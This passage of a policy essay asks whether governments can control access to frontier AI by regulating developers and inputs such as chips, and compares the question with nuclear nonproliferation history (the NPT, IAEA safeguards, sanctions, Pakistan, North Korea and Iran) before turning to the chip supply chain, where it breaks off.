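# Can governments control access to frontier AI by regulating developers and bottleneck inputs?

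## What would it mean to control access to frontier AI?

Controlling access to frontier AI means deciding who may build and who may use frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Governments are interested because some of the abilities that make these models useful also make them dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, reports that by the end of 2025, criminal groups and state-linked attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations. Several developers also added extra safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

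A government can try to control access to frontier AI by regulating the few companies that develop frontier models or by restricting what those companies need, especially advanced chips. Either way, it needs a control point, a stage in making or using the technology where it can monitor, limit or refuse access. The best candidates are bottleneck inputs, which the technology requires and few suppliers provide. Governments have taken this approach to nuclear material, though they also used inspections, sanctions and security guarantees.

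### From chips to users

Developers train frontier models on AI chips, which are processors built to do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Companies such as Nvidia design them, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the leading ones. A single chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the industry. That is about as much as a countertop microwave, and anyone could keep a chip at home. But training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, wired together to act as one machine, which requires a data centre. One of the biggest, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022. Epoch AI puts the site's capital cost at $35 billion.

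Many AI developers rent their compute (the computing power used to train or run a model) from cloud providers rather than owning the data centres themselves. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The developer trains the model in the data centre. Training requires compute, data (largely text and images from the internet), algorithms (the procedures by which the model learns) and people who know how to combine them. The model begins as a network of connections. It makes a prediction, for instance about the next word in a sentence, and the training algorithm compares this with the right answer and slightly adjusts the strength of the connections. After an enormous number of repetitions, those strengths, called weights, hold whatever the model has learned. The developer usually then trains the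 model further to make it more useful. A growing share of recent progress has come from this later stage and from giving models more compute while they answer.

Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights, and whoever holds the file can run the model. Most developers of frontier models keep the weights on servers they control and sell access. The user sends a request and gets an answer, and the developer can refuse the request, keep a record of it or close the account. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models benefit research and users with little money, but their developers cannot recall them, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and nobody monitors what users do with the models.

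Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed that a single copy might need only a few dozen chips. (Companies still spend most of their compute on running models, because they serve millions of people at once.)

### How to measure a training run

The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or one multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip.

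Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. It estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 24 times as much, to train Grok 4, which came out in 2025. Epoch AI also calculates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours of H100 chip time and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. The training would have taken a single H100 about 28,000 years, or 100,000 of them a little over 100 days.

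Epoch AI makes these estimates from outside the companies. xAI's public statements about its training runs are often vague, and for GPT-4 the institute based its estimate on the likely hardware and the length of the run, and labels the result low-precision. Where it lacks that information, it works backwards from a model's test scores. When it tried this method on models whose true totals it knew, the answers were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish GPT-4 from Grok 4, but not to enforce a legal threshold well. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates with low precision at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, could fall on either side of that threshold. The totals also cover only the final training run and not the experiments that led up to it, so they understate how much compute a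 developer needs.

Training capacity is also growing quickly. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects a single Microsoft site to have capacity for over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027.

### The control points

A government can step in at six places along this chain.

| Control point | What a government can do there | Where its reach ends |
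|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Demand a licence before chips go abroad | Smugglers, and foreigners who rent chips instead of buying them |
| Cloud provider | Make it check who its customers are and report very large jobs | Data centres abroad, and chips that developers own themselves |
| Developer | Demand notice of training runs, safety tests, limits on release | Developers in other countries |
| Holder of the weights | Demand security against theft, forbid publication | Copies that have already left |
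| Data owner | Restrict the sale or release of sensitive data | Data that is already public |
| User | Make services check identities, punish misuse | People who run a downloaded model on their own machines |

There is disagreement over whether governments should focus on how frontier AI is developed or how it is used. In most industries, governments restrict harmful uses and hold sellers liable for defective products. Sastry and colleagues think this would not be enough for frontier AI, because a copy of a model runs on so little hardware that regulators could not find every copy. A single use can also do great damage with little computing. If someone uses a model to design a new pathogen, the design can spread around the world after one session. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes a similar argument. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, containing it would mean monitoring even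 small clusters of chips, which would cost far more than never training the model.

The trouble with acting early is that nobody yet knows what the model will be good for. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, concedes that controls on compute are often blunt, and that a limit strict enough to catch a small dangerous model would also catch harmless models of the same size. The paper would reserve such controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate for afterwards.

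### The shorter chain in biotechnology

Biotechnology has a comparable chain with four stages. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus needs to know which virus to make and how, and needs sequence data, the string of letters that spells out its genes. They then need DNA with that sequence. Commercial suppliers make DNA to order, and some check the order and the customer before shipping, a practice called synthesis screening. The fourth stage is the laboratory work that turns the DNA into an infectious virus.

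Like model weights, knowledge and sequence data can be copied by anyone at almost no cost, while DNA and laboratory equipment are physical goods, like chips. AI mainly affects access to knowledge, because general-purpose models can now supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. How much this matters depends on how hard the physical stages remain for someone with good instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not settle that question because the evidence is hard to assess.

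The two chains also meet in specialised AI tools that developers train on biological data. Only 3% of 375 such tools have any safeguards, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the think tank BISI's summary of the expert report. Compute limits would not cover most of these tools, because they take too little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took fewer than 10²³ operations, at most a hundredth of what GPT-4 took.

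### What makes an input governable

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI.

An input is detectable if others can notice when somebody has or uses a lot of it. Like a steelworks, a large cluster of AI chips is detectable because neighbours can see it and the electricity company can tell how much power it uses. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

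A good is excludable if whoever holds it can keep others from using it. A car is excludable because the person with the keys decides who drives. Algorithms are more like jokes, which anyone can repeat after hearing them once. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to an encryption method called RSA.

An input is quantifiable if people can measure it in units they agree on. Researchers' talent has no such unit, but an inspector can count chips, and the manufacturer states how fast each one runs.

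Supply is concentrated when there are only a few sellers. If a village has one petrol station, its owner can stop everyone driving. Nobody has that power when supply is spread widely, as it is for blackberries. The supply of chips depends on a few firms such as TSMC and ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

The authors rate each ingredient, and the finished model, on all four properties:

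| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These judgements date from early 2024, and several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI. Heim and colleagues, who all co-wrote the longer paper, raise this point themselves and call such suspicion healthy. The high mark for detectability also needs qualifying, because most large data centres do ordinary computing and a satellite photograph does not show whether a particular one is used for AI. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer uses, when, and with how much internet traffic. That can be enough to distinguish training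 a model from serving it to users, but not to establish what the model is for.

The last column seems to me the most telling one, if the ratings are about right.

Few companies can make a frontier model, so a government knows which ones to regulate. But the model is a file, which is hard to detect and measure once it leaves the company.

### Four aims and three targets

People who disagree about whether access controls work often have different aims in mind.

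The most demanding aim is to prevent some actor from ever getting a capability. One stolen file can defeat this aim, and so can one rival who builds the same capability independently.

A government may aim only to delay access. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that, in August 2026, the most capable open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. If that gap holds, when a developer offers a dangerous hacking ability only through its own service, everybody else has about half a year before something similar is free to download. That delay helps a good deal if defenders use it to repair software, and very little otherwise.

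Another aim is to confine a capability to vetted users. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls this structured access and lists it among ways to limit proliferation. The case for it is strongest in cyber security, where defenders need the same abilities that attackers want. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) proposes schemes that would keep access open for national cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders in allied countries even when general access closes. The proposal responds to a restriction of June 2026, which came as an unexplained administrative letter and so hit allies indiscriminately. Confinement can therefore fail by shutting out legitimate users as well as by admitting the wrong ones.

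Finally, a government may only want to know who has the capability, without restricting anyone's access. It could use reporting duties, customer checks at cloud providers and perhaps an international register of chips. Outsiders can gather some of this information without legal powers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), for example, gives estimates of the compute that five leading developers use. The other aims depend on this one, since a government can hardly enforce a limit against a developer it has not found.

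What a measure can achieve also depends on whom it targets. A rival state can pay for its own data centres and try to build its own chip industry. It can also resort to theft, and company security is unlikely to hold against a well-resourced state, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). An identity check on a chatbot does little to stop a state that trains its own models. Companies have offices, bank accounts and customers, so fines and licences work on them, at least inside the country that issues them. Individuals and small groups cannot train a frontier model, because doing so costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They depend on what others provide, through an account or a download, so an export licence for chips does little to stop a lone attacker with a laptop.

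The US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, in force since October 2022, show that whether a measure succeeds depends on its aim. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. The controls therefore failed at denial, but they could still succeed at delay if Chinese developers ended up with less compute, or got it later, than they would have by buying freely. Smuggling also makes it harder to know who has the chips. A lawful sale leaves an invoice with the buyer's name on it, but smuggled chips are so hard to count that the highest estimate of their total is more than five times the lowest.

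## How was the spread of nuclear weapons kept to nine states?

People who think governments can contain a dangerous technology usually point first to nuclear weapons. Inspectors have counted nuclear material, unlike smuggled chips, for more than half a century. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them in 1989.

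In the 1960s few experts expected the number of nuclear states to stay so low. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might obtain a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. He relied on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who thought eight more states might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. McNamara expected many others to follow as the cost fell. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, describes these forecasts in the magazine Asterisk.

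Half of the states on that list built weapons at some point (China, India, Israel and South Africa). The others never did, although many of them could have. Robichaud counts about two dozen countries that keep some of the means to build a weapon in reserve. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, quotes a higher figure of 35 to 40 countries able to build a weapon within months, which Greenpeace attributed to Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Kennedy's warning was therefore roughly right about how many states would be able to build weapons, and the question is why so few did.

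### Why the material is the hard part

The physics of the bomb did not stay secret for long. In 1949 US intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would most likely have a weapon by mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came a few months after the prediction. People also take know-how with them when they move. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, Gernot Zippe worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union after the war, left in 1956, resumed the work at a German firm and patented the design.

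The most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon is producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). A state can make plutonium in a reactor and then extract it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel, a process called reprocessing. Or it can enrich uranium by raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily.

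About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by about 1%. A gas centrifuge spins a gaseous uranium compound very fast. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge adds so little, engineers connect hundreds or thousands, each feeding the next.

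Suppose a plant starts with those 1,000 atoms and loses no uranium-235. To reach 3.67%, a level suited to power-station fuel, it has to remove about 809 of the heavy atoms. By the time it reaches 60%, it has removed 988. It then needs to remove only 4 more to reach 90%, the usual level for a weapon. A state that holds uranium at 60% has therefore done nearly all the enrichment work needed for a weapon, which matters for Iran.

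During World War II, the United States enriched uranium by pushing it as a gas through porous barriers at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The plant employed about 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under a single roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. These figures come from the MIT nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). Only a rich industrial state could afford such a plant, and foreign governments could hope to spot it, which made fissile material a natural target for controls.

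### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to share the technology. The others agreed not to acquire weapons and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return they got a promise of help with civilian nuclear power. The nuclear states also promised to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, but set no deadline.

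Robichaud describes the treaty in its first few years as more signal than barrier. France and China stayed out until 1992. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also stayed out at first, and some of them had active weapons programmes. The treaty also allows members to enrich uranium and extract plutonium for peaceful purposes, so a member can come very close to a weapon without breaking a rule.

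A government that would rather not pay for a bomb may build one anyway if it fears that its neighbour is building one. The NPT reduced that fear with a public promise backed by inspections. Regional treaties had the same purpose. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), which bans nuclear weapons there. NPT membership grew from 46 states to 91 by 1975 and is now 191, according to Robichaud.

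### How IAEA safeguards work

IAEA safeguards work much like a stock check in a warehouse. The state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and gives the agency the design of each facility so that inspectors know where material could leave. The operator keeps accounts. At intervals the operator also measures everything on site and compares the result with the books:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

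The answer is rarely exactly zero, because instruments have errors and some material sticks to pipes. In a plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% could hide a loss of 80 kg.

The agency judges how serious a loss would be using the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one explosive device. It also sets a time within which it aims to detect a loss, based on how long the state would need to turn the material into weapon parts. A later discovery would come too late for other governments to act.

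| Material | Significant quantity | Aim for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Within about a month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Within about a month |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg | Within about three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Within about a year |

The 80 kg in the example would be ten significant quantities, so inspectors do not rely on the books alone. They also seal containers, leave cameras running, and visit to weigh and sample the material. They do not have to open every container. If a state had emptied 10 of 100 containers, an inspector who opened 20 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one empty one. When a state cannot or will not explain a discrepancy, the agency's 35-country Board of Governors can find the state in non-compliance and refer it to the UN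 Security Council.

These measures protect material that a state has declared, but they do much less to find undeclared material. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the outside world learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War, when special UN teams went in and destroyed it. In the 1990s the IAEA also discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium.

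The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must also report on activities such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacturing, and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. Inspectors may wipe surfaces for dust, because a few particles can reveal that someone enriched uranium in a building and to what level. The protocol was in force in 140 states when Robichaud wrote. It is voluntary, so a state that plans to cheat can decline it, though refusing tends to attract suspicion.

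### Suppliers, protectors and threats

In 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive. A year later the CIA listed ten more countries that might acquire nuclear weapons. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have done so since. Governments took several measures after the Indian test that may help explain why so few did.

The exporters of nuclear technology drew up a "trigger list" of goods that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. They also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets guidelines for sensitive exports. The guidelines are voluntary and bind a company only once its government has written them into law. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the group added guidelines for goods with both civilian and nuclear uses, such as precision machine tools.

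The superpowers also discouraged their allies from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States repeated its promises to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without them, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in the Warsaw Pact. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the warheads left on their soil in return for economic and security assistance. Russia's later attacks on Ukraine made that exchange look unwise. Kemp was already worried in 2014, when he told MIT News' *3 Questions* that events in Ukraine could lead states to rethink the value of nuclear weapons.

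The threat of punishment reinforced these arrangements. The Security Council authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007.

### Miller's case for sanctions

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of US sanctions has deterred countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Congress made that threat credible with laws passed in the late 1970s. From then on, leaders whose countries depended on American trade or protection expected sanctions if they started a programme, and did not start one. The leaders who started anyway had little to lose, so the sanctions that followed failed. Sanctions have a poor reputation in this field because Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb in spite of them, but Miller considers this record misleading because it leaves out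 the countries that the threat deterred.

Miller tested the argument with statistics on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of US sanctions episodes, and close studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that sanctions since the late 1970s had deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but had not halted those already under way. He also found that the only governments that still pursued the bomb were insulated and inward-looking.

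South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. It arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials threatened to withhold finance for a civilian reactor and hinted that the alliance was at risk, and in early 1976 South Korea cancelled the purchase.

Taiwan took longer to stop. It started its weapons program after China's first nuclear test in 1964 and had a Canadian-built research reactor well suited to making plutonium. The United States made it stop work on reprocessing in the late 1970s, but some activity continued in secret. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States, which then made Taiwan shut the reactor down.

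Both governments relied on the United States for protection against a hostile neighbour, which made them highly vulnerable to American pressure. Both had also started their programmes before Congress toughened the law. These two facts would explain why pressure could still stop them, when it has failed against states that started later and knew the penalties.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) finds that states with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, despite the common fear that nuclear power leads to them. Miller attributes this to the monitoring that the programmes attract, which can reveal weapons work, and to the fact that a country with such a programme has more to lose from sanctions.

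Other scholars accept most of this argument, with reservations. *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) discusses *Stopping the Bomb*, the book in which Miller developed it. One reviewer, Julia Macdonald, points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group appeared at about the same time as the American sanctions policy, so it is hard to tell which of them slowed proliferation. Another, Andrew Coe, thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. He argues that if the United States had let its allies have nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have done the same for its own, and both would have lost influence. In his view, the two rivals therefore colluded to stop everyone, and he doubts that the United States could have done it alone.

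Miller measures vulnerability to sanctions by economic and security dependence on the United States. But the states that depended most on American security were often ones the United States had promised to defend. Such a state may have gone without the bomb because it feared losing the alliance, or because the alliance already made it feel safe, and the two would look much the same in the statistics.

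### Kemp's case against supply-side controls

Supply-side controls depend on states needing foreign equipment to make fissile material. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that they have not needed it for decades. The basic gas centrifuge is a 1960s design that ordinary manufacturing has long been able to produce. By Kemp's estimate, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and perhaps cost as little as $20 million. It would also be extremely hard to detect.

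Kemp and his colleagues studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Accounts of their findings differ slightly. Jenkins writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help, while Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal resources. Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, had earlier judged in a study, since declassified and published by the National Security Archive, that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant for weapons, though it would need foreign help to do so quickly.

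Kemp lists Italy and Sweden among the countries that developed centrifuges independently, but neither built a bomb. If a state has centrifuges but no weapon, export controls on centrifuges cannot be the reason. Kemp concludes that governments should pay more attention to the reasons states want nuclear weapons, such as threats from neighbours or a wish for status.

Kemp does not want to abolish the controls. They force a state to develop its own machines and solve its own problems, which takes time, and they make high-performance centrifuges harder to get. Other routes to fissile material also remain difficult. Acton recounts in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that an American programme to enrich uranium with lasers ended in 1999 after 27 years and more than $2 billion in spending.

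Kemp also concedes that a state must know how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq did not. I think this concession matters more than it seems to. Libya and Iraq both wanted the bomb, while Sweden and Italy had the machines and stopped. Controls are meant to obstruct states that want a weapon, so Libya is a better test of them than Sweden. The $20 million also covers only the enrichment plant, and a state still has to design and build a weapon.

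### Pakistan and North Korea

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company. He went home with centrifuge designs and knowledge of who supplied the parts, and Pakistan bought many of the components from European firms. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's leader at the time, had said that his people would eat grass or leaves if they had to in order to get a bomb.

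American pressure did not last long enough to stop Pakistan. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over the enrichment programme, but resumed it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviets. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. By then Khan had become a supplier, and his network provided centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, which did not need approval from any member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to get it. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, after the United States and its allies had intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts.

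Inspectors found evidence against North Korea early, but the rest of the nonproliferation regime failed to stop it from building a nuclear weapon. The country joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992, 14 years before its first nuclear test, IAEA inspectors found that their samples did not match what it had declared about its plutonium. Negotiations and a partial freeze followed, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Sanctions had little effect because North Korea traded so little with the states imposing them, and an attack would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery.

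### Iran and the treaty in 2026

Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited uranium enrichment to 3.67% in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later enriched to 60%. Miller (2019) recommended that governments make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful when a state accepts a bargain. A state has little reason to make concessions if it expects sanctions to stay in place regardless.

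The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. This stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. The United States joined the attacks, and both countries struck nuclear facilities again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

Apart from a visit to the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, inspectors have not returned to the key facilities since June 2025. The agency therefore cannot conclude that Iran has diverted none of its declared material, according to a 13 November report seen by AFP and described in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly notes that a failure to verify does not prove diversion. It also reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12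 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the attacks prevented them, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

Bombing and inspection have worked against each other in Iran. The strikes damaged Iran's enrichment plants, and Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in October that he saw no sign of attempts to rebuild the damaged sites. But the agency has lost track of the uranium, and the Iranian government now bargains over inspectors' access. Its deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

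Other governments are divided. In November 2025 the IAEA board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand that Iran account for its uranium without delay. Russia and China voted against the demand, according to Radio Farda's *تصویب قطعنامهٔ آژانس؛ «ایران درباره ذخایر اورانیوم و تأسیسات هستهایش گزارش دهد»*. The board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, but Russia and China can veto any new sanctions there.

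Iran may also leave the treaty. Members of parliament were debating withdrawal in mid-November, according to the headline of Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later, the chairman of the parliament's security committee said that bills were ready and that members would pass one quickly if the state decided to leave, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

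The dispute also kept the NPT review conference in New York in May 2026 from adopting a final document. Members hold the conference every few years to review the treaty, and the final document needs everyone's consent. The draft stated that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Association, 2026) cites diplomats who said the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and wanted the text to condemn the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the document forward, and called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

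By the end of the 2026 conference, the draft final document had little substance left. *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) reports that negotiators had already removed every expression of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme. The last conference to agree on a final document was in 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each broke down over a single regional issue, and thinks the conferences should not focus on such issues. The treaty's obligations remain in force without a final document, but it is a bad sign that members cannot agree on what to say about the two countries that worry them most.

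### Did detection and peer pressure do the work?

Only some of the evidence supports the view that inspectors caught the states that cheated and other states brought them back into line. In 2014 Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counted nine states that had carried out secret nuclear work while members of the treaty, or were suspected of it. All but Iraq and Syria, he wrote, had given it up well short of a weapon. He must have left out North Korea, which did secret work as a member and now has the bomb.

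South Korea and Taiwan stopped because their protector threatened to withdraw support they could not replace, which "peer pressure" describes poorly. Detection, too, often came from outside the safeguards system. An informer exposed Taiwan's programme, and the extent of Iraq's was discovered only because of a war. Governments punish even widely known violations selectively. Kaplow (2015) argues that they consider which other treaties the violator has joined, because this helps them judge its intentions and whether punishment is likely to work.

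Many states also gave up on nuclear weapons before there was much of a regime to stop them. Sweden and Australia both considered acquiring a bomb, and both had ratified the NPT by early 1973. At that time the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not exist, Congress had not passed its sanctions laws, and Sweden had no formal American security guarantee. Robichaud thinks that most countries weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against the bomb. In his account, security guarantees, export controls and the threat of punishment all affected that decision, but a norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, which grew out of horror at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, may matter more. He argues that the weapons now have little military or political value for most members of the treaty.

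The norm is the hardest of these causes to test, because a government that forgoes nuclear weapons for fear of sanctions may give the same moral reasons as one that finds them abhorrent. The other causes also affect how much a state wants a bomb. A state has less use for one if it is under American protection or if its neighbours accept inspections.

Most countries without nuclear weapons probably lack them because they didn't want them, including nearly all of those that could have built them. Pressure seems to have stopped a few countries that wanted the bomb but depended on the United States. Supply-side controls delayed determined states and raised their costs, and probably hindered badly run programmes such as Libya's the most. Detecting weapons programmes let governments direct other measures at them, but detection alone achieved little in North Korea.

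The evidence can't show much more precisely how much each cause contributed, because only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, and export controls, sanctions laws and stronger guarantees all arrived within a few years of India's test. Individual cases are more informative than the totals. Sweden shows that a capable state may stop without much outside pressure. North Korea shows that even a poor and isolated state can build nuclear weapons despite sanctions, export controls and inspections if it wants them badly enough.

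## Are AI chips a bottleneck in the way that enriched uranium is?

Nuclear export controls hindered some states even though, according to Kemp, ordinary manufacturing can produce a basic centrifuge. Advanced AI chips are far harder to make. No country makes the best ones alone, and only one company in the world makes one of the machines required. In that respect, chips are a tighter bottleneck than enriched uranium. But each bomb needs its own uranium, whereas anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it without the chips used to train it.

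### From design to finished chip

An AI chip consists mainly of a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which store data and feed it to the logic die. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the design of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million of them in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s.

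TSMC manufactures the logic dies on discs of silicon called wafers. It took a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. These shares cover all chips made to order, including simple ones for televisions, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chip manufacturing. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that TSMC earns 79% of its wafer revenue from processes labelled 7 nanometres or smaller. The labels name generations of manufacturing, and a smaller number generally means that more transistors, the switches that do the calculating, fit into the same area.

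Three companies make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean firms SK hynix and Samsung had 50% and 33% of the revenue, and the American firm Micron had 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Nvidia can't easily do without any of them. The market researcher TrendForce, cited in ZDNet Korea's *삼성·SK·마이크론, 엔비디아향 HBM4 퀄 2분기 완료* (2026), expected Nvidia to buy from all three because no single supplier could meet the needs of its new Rubin chip.

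Packaging connects the logic to the memory. This takes thousands of fine wires, so both sit on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring. TSMC makes Nvidia's logic dies and also packages its chips. China is stronger in packaging than in most other steps of the supply chain, because chip companies have outsourced assembly to Chinese firms for decades.

The narrowest point in the chip supply chain is lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* puts ASML's output at about 70 EUV machines a year, at $200 million to $300 million each. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, including mirrors that the German firm Carl Zeiss needs months to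 make and align. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that long dominated lithography, never managed to build an EUV machine.

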